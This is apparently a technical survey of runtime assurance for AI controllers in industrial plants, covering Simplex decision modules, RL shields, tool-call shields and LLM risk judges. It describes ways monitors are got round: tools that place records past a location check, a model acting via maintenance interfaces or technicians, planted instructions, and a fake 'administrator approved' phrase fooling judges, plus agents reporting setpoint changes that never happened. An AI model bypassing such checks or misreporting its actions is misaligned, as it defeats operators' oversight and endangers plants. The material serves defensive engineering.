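Traditional Simplex needs a baseline controller that has been proved safe, and many plants don't have one. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.) The decision module checks both controllers' plans while the plant is running, so both controllers can be unverified.

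The module always stores a backup plan, which is a sequence of commands it has already checked. The sequence must be permanently safe, meaning that the plant stays within its limits through every command and then for as long as the last command repeats. This must hold for every disturbance the plant model allows.

At each time step:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The baseline controller builds a candidate sequence that begins with this command and ends somewhere safe.
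3. The *update* function checks the candidate against the plant model. If the candidate is permanently safe, it replaces the stored sequence. Otherwise the stored sequence stays.
4. The *step* function sends the first command in the stored sequence to the plant and removes it from the sequence. If only one command is left, the function keeps repeating it.

Suppose the yard vehicle is 7 m from the obstacle and the advanced controller proposes to continue at 4 m/s. The candidate is "continue, brake, brake, brake, brake, hold", with half a second for each command. It needs 6 m, so the module accepts it and the vehicle moves 2 m. The obstacle is now 5 m away, and the advanced controller proposes to continue again. The new candidate also needs 6 m, so the module rejects it and runs the rest of the stored sequence, "brake, brake, brake, brake, hold". This needs 4 m, so the vehicle stops 1 m short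 of the obstacle.

By the safety theorem, the plant stays within its limits whatever the two controllers do, provided that the first stored sequence is permanently safe and the module accepts only permanently safe sequences. The proof is by induction. Suppose the stored sequence is permanently safe at one step. The update function either keeps it or replaces it with another permanently safe sequence, and the step function then carries out the first command. The remaining commands are permanently safe from the new state because they are the rest of a permanently safe sequence. So the next step, and every step after it, also begins with a permanently safe sequence.

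The proof still holds when replies are late, because the module continues with the stored sequence if a controller crashes or takes too long. But a language model that replies every 30 seconds can't propose a command every half second, and the vehicle would brake whenever a proposal was missing. The advanced controller would therefore need to include a conventional program that turns the model's route into commands.

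Safety alone is easy to achieve. A module that rejected every proposal would satisfy the theorem, and the vehicle would never leave its parking space. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, on transparency. It states that the plant follows the advanced controller at every step if three conditions hold:

- Every command the advanced controller proposes leaves a safe way out.
- The baseline controller finds a safe sequence whenever one exists.
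- The decision module accepts every sequence that is permanently safe.

A language model is likely to fail the first condition at times. The plant would still be safe, but the backup controller would take over more often, making the model less useful.

### The robots and the F-16s

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In the first, robots started around a circle with a radius of 10 units and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. To weaken the controllers, the team cut their calculations short. With seven robots, the baseline controller proposed paths that crossed at step 11, and the stored sequence kept the robots apart. With twelve, the module rejected proposals ten times. All twelve still reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

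The second simulation had groups of F-16s flying toward the center of a circle. The baseline controller was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft, which the team extended to larger groups. A separation under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision, but the decision module required at least 1,500 feet.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the neural networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
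|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Two aircraft collide | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the neural networks alone sent the aircraft on much wider detours. With fifteen, the aircraft formed something like a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

Computing time may be a problem for the largest group, which had fifteen aircraft. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time, and the controllers made a decision every two seconds. Between decisions, the laptop could simulate about 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds for each of the fifteen if it simulated them one at a time. The aircraft needed almost a minute to reach the center, so a real system would need to simulate them in parallel.

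### An accurate plant model

The F-16 simulation also used the same plant model to simulate the aircraft and to make the decision module's predictions. A margin of half a foot gives little assurance if the real aircraft turn slightly more slowly than the model predicts. Mehmood and colleagues state their assumption that the plant model is accurate, and note that conventional control design also relies on it.

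Suppose the yard vehicle is carrying a heavy load that halves its braking to 1 m/s², so it now needs 8 m to stop. The proof assumes an empty vehicle and does not cover this case. A module that makes the same assumption will switch when the obstacle is between 4 and 6 m away, and the vehicle will hit it at 2 to 2.8 m/s.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured this effect on a real robot. The robot had to follow a path without straying more than 1 m to either side, as a delivery robot on a sidewalk might. Their main aim was to enlarge the recoverable region so that the advanced controller could stay in charge for longer, and they did this in two ways.

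First, the team used two baseline controllers. One moves at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other moves at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. The advanced controller may continue as long as either baseline controller could recover. Second, the team computed separate regions for different path curvatures in advance, which took about 100 minutes for each controller. During operation, the module considers only the curvatures on the path just ahead, so a sharp bend elsewhere doesn't shrink the region.

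The gain from using both baseline controllers was modest. The team ran 1,000 simulations of each setup, reversing the robot's steering for three seconds to create a fault. On average, the switch came 0.41 m from the path with one baseline controller alone, 0.39 m with the other alone, and 0.44 m with both. The robot never strayed more than 1 m from the path, even though the module predicted only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead.

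Those simulations used the same simplified equations as the safety calculation, which left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. On the real robot, the module had to look much further ahead. The totals below combine tests on three circular tracks, with each baseline controller alone and with both together.

| How far ahead the module predicted | Baseline takeovers | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest distance from the path |
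|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

All three violations at 0.5 seconds came from the design with two baseline controllers. The larger region therefore needed a longer prediction to be safe on hardware. A longer prediction makes the module switch earlier, which offsets part of the gain from the larger region.

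The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well within the 50-millisecond control period. A neural network trained on recordings of a person steering the robot then drove it. Over three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path, and the baseline controllers took over three times, not counting the start and finish. This is good evidence that shielding works for a learned controller, but the network had one narrow task, and nobody has shown the same for a language model.

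An industrial site could follow the same procedure by provoking faults under supervision and moving the switching point until violations stop. This gives evidence only for the conditions tested. In a power grid, a line that the model shows as closed may be open, which changes the prediction for the rest of the grid.

### Trustworthy state estimates

The decision module also needs the plant's current state. Phan and colleagues assume that the module can observe the full state, and note that reconstructing a partly hidden state from past readings is error-prone. Yang and colleagues assume reliable hardware.

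A known error is easy to allow for. If the yard vehicle's range sensor can be wrong by up to 1 m, the switching distance becomes 7 m. An object that the sensor misses entirely is harder to allow for. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian left out of the system's description of the scene. Every later step of reasoning can then be formally correct but rely on an inaccurate description.

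This is a particular danger when a general-purpose model describes the scene. If the model wrongly reports that the yard is clear and the decision module accepts the report, the same mistake leads to both a bad command and its approval. The module should read its own sensors instead. Duplicating the same software doesn't help much, because the copies can share a fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control, using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor so that they have fewer failures in common.

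In *Narrow and Deep*, agents reported setpoint changes that had not happened. A decision module that relied on such reports would calculate the recoverable region correctly but check the wrong plant state against it.

### A backup that works from every permitted state

Mehmood and colleagues suggest that fixed-wing aircraft, which can't stop, could fly in circles that don't cross. For a waterworks or a power grid, the baseline controller needs electricity, supplies and working equipment for as long as the emergency lasts.

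A general-purpose model can shrink the recoverable region without moving the plant toward a limit. Suppose it can issue work orders and takes a standby pump out of service for maintenance. The water level is unchanged, but the recoverable region is smaller because the baseline controller has one pump fewer. The decision module has to recalculate the region whenever the available equipment changes, and it should check requests to remove equipment as it checks other commands.

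Sites can also depend on each other. The recoverable region for each of the 40 pumping stations might be valid only if the sewer downstream can take that station's flow. If a storm makes all 40 switch to their baseline controllers and pump hard at the same time, the sewer may overflow, even though each station's region was calculated correctly on its own. Stations that share a pipe therefore need one recoverable region that covers them all.

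### No route around the decision module

The safety theorem covers only commands that go through the decision module. Sha similarly requires that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple component or the software that connects them. The simple component must also run on time and work correctly despite the faults the designers planned for. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware, because they could crash an operating system they shared with the module.

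That protects against crashes and endless loops. But a general-purpose model has tools that give it other ways to act. It might edit the file that holds the module's limits, send a setpoint through a maintenance interface, or ask a technician to open a valve by hand. It may do so because the tool works and it is trying to finish a job, without intending to evade the module.

The site should therefore list every tool the model can use and trace which systems each one can reach. The module's limits, software and sensor connections should be on equipment the model can't write to. Isolation can't stop a person from following bad advice, so the independent safety system still has to cover whatever a technician might do at the valve.

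*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of learned systems that predict the effects of actions, calls on designers to report the safe set, the stopping set, the control authority, the maximum delay and the sensors the protection depends on. It also notes that runtime assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, so an alarm alone is not enough.

### Foundation models inside Simplex designs

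In late 2026, researchers proposed at least two ways to use Simplex with foundation models, the class of large AI models that includes language models.

Zheng and colleagues propose a Foundation Model Assurance Stack. This is a research agenda, and they report no experiments with it. It has three parts that prepare evidence before operation, and a Simplex layer that uses the evidence while the system runs:

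| Part | What it gives the Simplex layer |
|---|---|
| System design, with foundation models as assistants | Explicit descriptions of objects, conditions and uncertainty that a monitor can check |
| Testing | Known failures, and thresholds for intervention |
| Verification | Proven properties, monitors and safety constraints |

Simplex designs separate what a model can do from what it has authority to do. The model may contribute to perception and planning, but its output affects the plant only while the monitored conditions hold. Some limits are proven, while others are thresholds that engineers chose after testing, such as the robot's 0.75-second prediction. That prediction worked in 70 takeovers, which is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that it will work in the next one.

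*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system from the company MSBAI and reports experiments. The system applies the Simplex pattern to a hierarchy of software agents. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks them against hard limits, and a validated physics calculation or algorithm makes the final decision. Language models translate people's instructions into a structured form and help people review evidence, but they make no consequential decisions.

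Most of the results concern engineering software. On aircraft shapes the system had not seen before, the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1 percent to 74 percent, over 100 cases with one attempt each. With better access to reference material and task-specific training, the system's success rate at operating a visualization program rose from 55 to 75 percent. These gains are useful, but a failed simulation can be rerun. The results don't test whether a baseline controller takes over in time to prevent an irreversible failure, such as a tank overflowing. Control of a nuclear reactor, the application closest to an industrial plant, is still a research target.

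Zheng and colleagues would let the model contribute to the advanced controller, whereas Grosvenor and colleagues would keep language models out of consequential safety decisions altogether. Letting the model contribute is reasonable where engineers know the recoverable region well, as with a braking vehicle, because the proof doesn't depend on the quality of the advanced controller. Keeping it out is wiser where engineers have had to estimate the region by experiment, as in many chemical processes.

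Even a perfect recoverable region covers only physical safety. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most runtime assurance work checks for immediate dangers such as collisions. Its own framework checks whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to complete its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget. A yard vehicle could keep 6 m from every obstacle and still run out of battery and block the main gate. A site needs this check too, because a language model is more likely to choose the route than to apply the brakes.

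Switching is also a disproportionate response to a single bad command, because the model loses control of everything the baseline controller takes over. Zheng and colleagues propose switching only for serious failures and handling smaller ones with a shield, which blocks or replaces one action and leaves the model in control.

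## Limits on actions: shields from safe reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behavior to collect as much numerical reward as possible. It learns which actions are dangerous mostly by taking them.

That would be unacceptable in a plant, so researchers developed shields. A shield checks each action before it takes effect and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation of a formal rule. It is computed from that rule and a model of the plant. The check doesn't depend on how the learner chose the action, so in principle a shield can also check a language model's tool calls.

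### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build one in four steps:

1. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so G(level < 100) means that the level always stays below 100.
2. They describe the plant as a finite set of states, with everything that could happen after each action. This description, called an abstraction, can be coarse, but it must not leave out anything the real plant can do.
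3. A program treats the plant's operation as a game. The environment picks any event the abstraction allows, the controller picks an action, and the controller loses if the rule is ever violated. The program finds the winning region, which is every state from which the controller can keep the rule forever, whatever the environment does.
4. In each state, the shield allows the actions that are certain to lead back into the winning region, and no others.

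Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rule always holds as long as the abstraction is correct. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning it blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some plant that fits the abstraction.

A shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second approach also works with a finished controller that can't accept a list. If the controller ranks several actions, the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one, which keeps the outcome closer to the controller's objective.

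### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-liter hot-water tank. Between 1 and 2 liters a second flow in when the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 liter a second always flows out. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three one-second steps to limit wear. The learner must save heating energy by discovering how energy use depends on the water level.

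The rule has four parts. Two of them are G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). Another is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

This means if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. The last part is the same with "open" and "close" swapped.

The highest level at which the valve may open follows from the worst case, in which 2 liters a second flow in and nothing flows out for three seconds. In whole liters, the level may not exceed 99, so

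level + 3 × (2 − 0) ≤ 99, which gives level ≤ 93

Opening the valve at 94 liters could bring the tank to 100. Closing it could, in the worst case, drain 1 liter a second for three seconds. The level has to stay at 1 liter or above, so the valve may close only at 4 liters or more. The program computes a shield with the same two thresholds.

Unlike a simple limit on the level, the shield also accounts for the valve's recent history. At 95 liters, a closed valve must stay closed, but a valve that has already been open for three seconds may stay open for one more, because that adds at most 2 liters and the valve can then close.

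The game for this tank has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in under a second. In simulation, two standard learning algorithms found the best way to run the tank with or without the shield, but much sooner with it. The team also trained a simulated car to drive around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed.

The game enters one of the 602 states, called the paradise state, when the plant does something the abstraction rules out. This counts as a win for the controller, so the program makes no provision for such events. For example, if a pressure surge raised the inflow to 3 liters a second, opening the valve at 93 liters could bring the level to 102.

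The number of states also grows quickly as tanks are added. If two such tanks shared a supply pipe, the shield might have to track 602 × 602 = 362,404 combinations. With five tanks, there would be about 79 trillion.

### Accepting some risk

In many plants no available action is certain to be safe, and a strict shield would block nearly everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one instead. Their shield allows an action a if

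δ × r(a) ≤ r(safest)

Here r is the chance of an eventual violation if every later choice is the safest available, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing.

The team tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man and on simulated service robots in a warehouse. Shielded learners had fewer violations, performed better, and needed far fewer practice runs. The calculation was feasible because safety depended only on the robots' positions. Leaving out which jobs the robots had finished made the model at least ten billion times smaller.

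This kind of shield no longer provides the overall guarantee, because small risks add up. Suppose always taking the safest action from any point onward carries a 1 percent risk of an eventual violation, and the controller keeps choosing an action that raises this to 2 percent. Each choice adds an immediate risk of about 1 percent. After 50 of them, the chance that a violation has happened is about 1 − 0.99^50, or 40 percent, even though the shield allowed every one.

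Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can fully solve this. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.) In a version of their example, an agent faces situation A or situation B with equal probability. In each, one action is safe and the other certainly causes a violation. The rule allows a 50 percent chance of violation overall.

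An agent that would gamble only in A satisfies the rule, and so does one that would gamble only in B. An agent that would gamble in both always causes a violation. When A occurs and the agent tries to gamble, the shield cannot determine what the agent would have done in B. Allowing the gamble lets some agents break the rule, while blocking it interferes with others that were within the rule. A shield therefore can't both guarantee the limit and leave every acceptable agent alone.

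Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield calculates as if the agent would take the worst possible action in every situation that didn't occur. It keeps the guarantee, but in their tests it allowed no more than a strict shield. An optimistic shield, which calculates as if the agent would take the best action, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weaker. They also build shields from records of past operation. These keep the guarantee and become more permissive as records accumulate, but can need a great many. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another shield with a strict guarantee, for plants with finitely many states and known safety behavior. Its guarantee holds both during and after learning.

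All these methods need probabilities, which can be hard to get at an industrial site. Maintenance records may give the chance that a pump fails in the next hour, but the chance that a contractor leaves the wrong valve open probably isn't available.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

An online shield avoids the huge advance calculation by analyzing only the states the plant could reach soon. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), the shield does this analysis between decisions. For example, while a robot drives down a corridor, the shield computes which turns will be safe at the end of it.

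They tested the idea on a two-player version of the game Snake. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in the worst case, whereas an earlier shield for a similar problem needed about six hours of advance calculation to cover 10 steps. The shielded learner won about 96 percent of its games, compared with about 54 percent for the unshielded one.

An online shield doesn't check what could happen beyond its horizon. In the water tank, a shield with a two-second horizon would allow the valve to open at 95 liters, since the level could reach no more than 99 in that time. But the valve would then have to stay open for a third second, and the level could reach 101. The horizon must therefore be at least as long as the longest time an action commits the system. That is three seconds for this valve, but might be several hours for a generator that can't stop soon after it starts.

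Computing time grows exponentially with the horizon and has no guaranteed upper limit. The method is therefore suitable only where the agent can wait for an answer, as it often can when planning deliveries but not when controlling a tank that is filling.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues later examined whether learners trained with a shield pick up safe habits, in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In most of their experiments, these learners behaved less safely once the shield was removed than learners trained without one. This happened even when the shield penalized the learner for each blocked action. A site that trains a controller with a shield should plan to keep the shield after training.

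### Shield or Simplex?

A shield and a Simplex decision module both act before safety is lost, but they differ in what they compute and in how much control they take away:

| | Shield | Simplex decision module |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers compute beforehand | The safe actions in every state of a simplified plant | The states from which one baseline controller can recover |
| What happens at an intervention | The shield blocks or replaces one action | The baseline controller takes over the plant |
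| What engineers need to know | Everything the plant might do after each action | How the plant behaves under the baseline controller |
| What the rule can cover | States, and the order and timing of actions | Usually states only |

Online shields and Black-Box Simplex move much of the first row's work into operation.

Könighofer and colleagues argue that a shield interferes less, since the agent may choose any safe action instead of handing over to a particular controller. A shield can also intervene later. The freight-yard vehicle's decision module had to switch 6 m from an obstacle because the baseline controller could only brake. A shield could also count steering around the obstacle as a way out and let the vehicle get closer. This advantage can disappear if the abstraction is coarse, because the shield then has to block actions that might be safe in the real plant.

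Simplex is the better choice when the agent stops responding. A gate that checks tool calls cannot intervene if the language model proposes none, and the tank may be draining in the meantime. A site that shields a language model therefore still needs a baseline controller.

### Actions with names, amounts and text

The tank's learner has two actions, open and close. A language model's tool call has a name and arguments, such as a tank number, an amount and a reason, and there is no finite list of possible reasons. Whether a call is acceptable may also depend on the result of an earlier call, which could be a paragraph of text.

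*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts shielding to such agents by turning a written manual into a shield. In its main example, the manual requires a distance check before any booking, forbids flights under 500 km, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is left. A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

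The system splits the problem into three parts:

- Temporal logic covers the order of calls. As with the water tank, a program solves a game and marks the unsafe calls at each point. It also marks the calls that make progress toward finishing the task.
- A constraint solver checks the arguments. It blocks the business-class booking and finds a permitted value, "economy".
- A second language model, the labeler, reads the task and any free-text results and converts them into fixed labels, such as "500 km or more". The other two parts then work on the labels.

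The shield tracks each route separately, so checking the distance to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. A shield in a plant would likewise need to track each tank separately, so that isolating tank 3 does not satisfy a rule about tank 4.

MENTOR can enforce its decisions in two ways. The prompt shield refuses a forbidden tool call after the agent makes it, and returns the relevant rule with a suggested call. The token shield acts while the agent is writing, by giving zero probability to text that could only complete a forbidden tool name. It needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which suppliers of commercial models often don't provide.

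The suggestions matter because an agent tends to get stuck when its calls are blocked without them. In one test, a competing system that used a language model as judge misread the manual and blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups. Another competitor correctly blocked the business-class request in 13 of 20 runs, but without suggestions the agent failed to book any flight in 5 of them.

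Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs completed it and followed the manual. These are the results for two commercial models with the prompt shield, in percent of tasks:

| Type of task | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini shielded | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, such as installing software | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
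| Patient care in a fictional clinic | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

The smallest gains could be chance, because there were only 43 to 57 tasks of each type. Most of the other gains are substantial, but the shielded models still failed at least one run in five on 23 to 74 percent of tasks. The score counts both unfinished tasks and forbidden actions as failures, although the difference between them is crucial in a plant.

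The prompt shield added only modest extra work. Qwen3, a small open model, proposed an average of 3.1 to 4.3 calls per task without a shield, 4.2 to 6.2 with the prompt shield, and 6.5 to 14.2 with the token shield, depending on the type of task. The labeler cost at most 1.2 US cents per task.

If a rule is wrong, a shield that only blocks calls may stop useful work, but one that also recommends the next call may lead the agent to do something harmful that it wouldn't otherwise have done. So in a plant, the suggested calls need as much review as the forbidden ones.

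### Violations that no single call reveals

Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, concentrate on sequences in which each call is acceptable on its own. ("V&V" is verification and validation.) In one of their military examples, an agent gets permission for an aircraft to fly under a protected medical marking. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a medical flight. It then amends the cargo list, whose free text mentions ammunition. The flight becomes a violation only when it crosses the front line.

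This shield has separate monitors for place, time and the meaning of text. Before each call takes effect, the shield applies it to a copy of the simulated world, runs all three monitors, and undoes the change. Only approved calls reach the real simulation. The checks took about 5 microseconds per event on average, not counting the time the language model took.

The team wrote nine attacks for this scenario. Each monitor alone let seven succeed, and the best pair let three succeed. All three monitors together stopped every attack, provided that the shield refused even probable violations. A simpler guardrail that checked each call without its history missed six attacks and refused a third of the legitimate sequences. Since the team designed both the attacks and the rules, the perfect score is weak evidence that the shield would stop attacks nobody anticipated.

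To measure the cost, they ran 400 simulated evacuations with a scripted planner that had no information about the rules on sharing medical records:

| | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached a violation | 77.0% | 0% |
| Runs that delivered the record | 100% | 85.0% |

The shield blocked at least one call in 308 runs. In 248 of these (80.5 percent), the planner found a permitted way to deliver the record. It stopped without delivering the record in the other 60, where no permitted destination was reachable. The blocked calls added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

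An industrial site should expect a similar loss and decide beforehand how to handle the blocked tasks. An undelivered record can wait for an officer, but if the blocked task was the only way to keep a reservoir full, someone has to find another way quickly.

The scripted planner responded sensibly to each refusal, but a language model may not. A small trial used Llama 3.2 3B, a model that runs on a laptop, with malicious instructions planted in its input. The model reached a violation in 6 of 12 runs without the shield and in none of 12 with it. Without malicious instructions, it reached a violation in 1 of 12 unshielded runs, yet the shield refused an average of 4.6 calls per run. Much of the work the shield blocked in these runs would probably have been harmless.

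The team then attacked the shield. Three tools could put a medical record somewhere forbidden without passing the location check, so the agent could replicate a record to a place where it was not allowed to send one. This is the same weakness as a route around a Simplex decision module. The team found one of the three only because a live agent came across it by chance. They now run a test that tries every record-placing tool on a forbidden destination and checks that each attempt is refused.

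### Who writes the rules

A shield enforces the rule it is given, even if that rule differs from what people at the site intended. Engineers can write the water tank's rule in four lines, but a treatment works has many procedures, and formalizing them all by hand would take far longer.

MENTOR uses language models for this. One model translates the manual into formal rules, and another generates example sequences and labels each as compliant or not. A program applies the rules to the sequences and compares the results with the labels. Where they differ, the models revise the rules or the labels, whichever seem wrong, and a third model settles the remaining disagreements.

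The agent's success depends heavily on which model writes the rules. In the operations tasks, the Qwen3 agent succeeded in all three runs on 64 percent of tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, 68 percent with GPT-5.5's rules, and 34 percent with rules from a Claude Sonnet model. The choice of labeler can matter even more. Qwen3 succeeded on 80 percent of the clinic tasks with GPT-4.1 as labeler, but on only 2 to 7 percent with most small open models. With a small model that the team had trained for labeling, it succeeded on 68 percent.

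Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the rules and the examples does not prove the rules correct. Both come from the same manual, and Claude Opus 5 ran the whole loop in their experiments, so the test still passes if the model misreads a sentence the same way twice.

A misreading can also affect the plant model. Suppose the tank's manual gives the inflow as "normally 1 liter a second", and the language model records this as the maximum. The shield would then allow the valve to open when the tank holds up to 96 liters. At the true maximum of 2 liters a second, the tank could reach 102 liters and overflow, even though the safety proof is mathematically correct for the recorded maximum.

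People make such mistakes too. In the shield that Kekatos and colleagues built, two checks looked up the same permission under different names. The hand-written tests missed the mismatch, but in randomly generated scenarios the shield refused all 33 legitimate requests of one kind.

A language model is still useful for a first draft, because it can read a long manual quickly and MENTOR links each rule to the sentence it came from. A process engineer should then compare every rule with its sentence, and take flow rates and other physical limits from equipment data or measurements. Someone who has not seen the rules should write some of the test cases, including cases just above and below each limit, such as opening the valve at 93 and 94 liters. The site should also run the shield on past records to see which actions it would have blocked. If these include something that experienced operators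 do every day, that points to a mistake in either the rule or the practice.

When the manual changes, the site has to repeat the review. Like a Simplex decision module, the shield should also read numbers such as the tank level directly from the sensors, not through the labeler.

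## Which rules an automatic check can enforce

Some rules are beyond any gate, however well engineers build it. Suppose a general-purpose model helps to run a small waterworks, where it can order chemical doses, start and stop pumps, and read reports from staff. The site gives it three rules:

- Never add more than 40 kg of treatment chemical in a day.
- Do not act on an unreliable report.
- After an outage, restore the supply.

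A gate can enforce the dose rule by adding up numbers. Enforcing the report rule takes judgment, which will sometimes be wrong. A gate that only stops actions can't enforce the supply rule, because that rule requires something to happen.

### Violations that show in a finite record

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that a monitor that watches a program and halts it before a forbidden step can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule whose every violation can be seen in a finite record of events and can't be undone by anything that happens later. If the log shows 38 kg of chemical and then another 3 kg, the site has broken the dose rule, whatever it does for the rest of the day.

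A monitor can't enforce the supply rule this way. A day, a week or even a month without water isn't yet a violation, because the supply could still return the next day, so there is never a moment when the monitor could step in to prevent one.

A monitor can't enforce the rule "Restore the supply within four hours," even though the deadline makes it a safety property, since a record of four hours and one minute without water shows that the rule was broken. Halting the program would not stop the clock, as Schneider points out about a similar rule.

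*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a clock tick or a breakdown. To enforce a rule, the monitor must be able to prevent the event that completes a violation. A monitor that can refuse restart commands can therefore enforce "do not restart a pump within ten minutes of a trip", but not "restart the pump within ten minutes of a trip". The second rule is violated when the ten minutes run out, which the monitor can't prevent.

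### Exact checks before irreversible actions

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends these results to language-model agents whose tool calls may be irreversible. The gate judges each proposed action against the record of past ones. Ray sets two requirements:

- The gate is sound if no series of proposals, however bad, can lead to a violation.
- The gate is transparent if it never alters a series of proposals that would have obeyed the rule anyway.

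Ray proves that a gate with exact answers to every question in the rule, such as how large a dose is, can meet both requirements for safety properties and no other rules. The rule must also be simple enough to track with the gate's memory.

Ray's counterexample is a rule that every payment must eventually get a confirmation. A plant might require the model to eventually reopen every valve it closes. When the model proposes to close a valve, the record doesn't show whether it will reopen the valve later. A gate that blocks the closure may interfere with a model that would have reopened the valve, but if the gate allows the closure, the model may never reopen it. Some monitors in older theory hold an action back until the matching one arrives. This could work for a payment request, but it wouldn't help a crew that needs the valve shut while they repair a pipe.

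The dose rule is much easier to enforce. The gate keeps the day's running total s and allows a new dose v only if s + v ≤ 40 kg. When the total is 38 kg, it allows 2 kg and blocks 3 kg. It needs only the amounts and a trusted clock to show when a new day begins.

Running totals also make it possible for software to warn engineers about a rule that can never trigger, perhaps because someone made a mistake in its conditions. If the totals only rise, and the rules compare them only with fixed limits, a program can always determine whether a rule can trigger, though the search may be slow. Ray proves that no program can always do this if the rules may use two unlimited counters that go down as well as up and test for zero.

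### Rules that need judgment

No instrument measures whether a report is unreliable. The site could use a second language model to score the risk of each proposed action, and have the gate block every action that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more permitted actions.

Suppose the waterworks model proposes 200 actions a day, of which two break the report rule. The judge misses 2 percent of violations and wrongly blocks 5 percent of permitted actions:

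- Violations that get through: 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 a day, or one every 25 days.
- Permitted actions that the gate blocks: 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 a day.

The gate makes about twelve blocks a day, and ten are mistakes. Operators will soon learn that the judge's blocks are usually wrong, and may start approving blocked actions without much thought. A stricter threshold makes this worse. If it cut misses to 0.5 percent but raised false blocks to 20 percent, a violation would get through only once every 100 days, but the gate would block about 40 good actions a day.

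Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard statistical result, to show that for any given information, the two kinds of error have a best possible trade-off. Better information can improve that trade-off, but a new threshold or combination of judges using the same information cannot.

Current judges may be a long way from the 2 and 5 percent in the example. Ray had 23 judges score 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on AI agents. With a target of missing at most 5 percent of attacks, the calibration method set every judge to block everything, because the benchmark had too few attacks to justify anything less strict. With a 10 percent target, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed only 1 percent of attacks but blocked 78 percent of legitimate instructions. At the waterworks, that rate would block 154 good actions a day. These judges had only the instructions, so a judge that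 also had the plant's records might do better.

An attacker can also write text to mislead the judge. When Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested. Anyone who can write a maintenance note could include such a phrase.

Sites can avoid some of this by turning parts of a judgment into exact checks. In another of Ray's tests, models rated the risk of 123 pairs of identical actions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user, who had authority to give it, and the other came from a tool's output, which had none. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorized action as riskier in 116 pairs, one with 3 billion did so in 15, and one with half a billion never did. Ordinary software can record where an instruction came from, so the gate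 doesn't need a model to judge that. The waterworks could check the signature on a report in the same way, but not whether its author had read the right gauge.

### Whether a second judge helps

A second judge could greatly reduce misses if the two judges made their mistakes independently. If either judge can block an action and each misses 2 percent of violations, only 0.04 percent of violations (0.02 × 0.02) would get past both.

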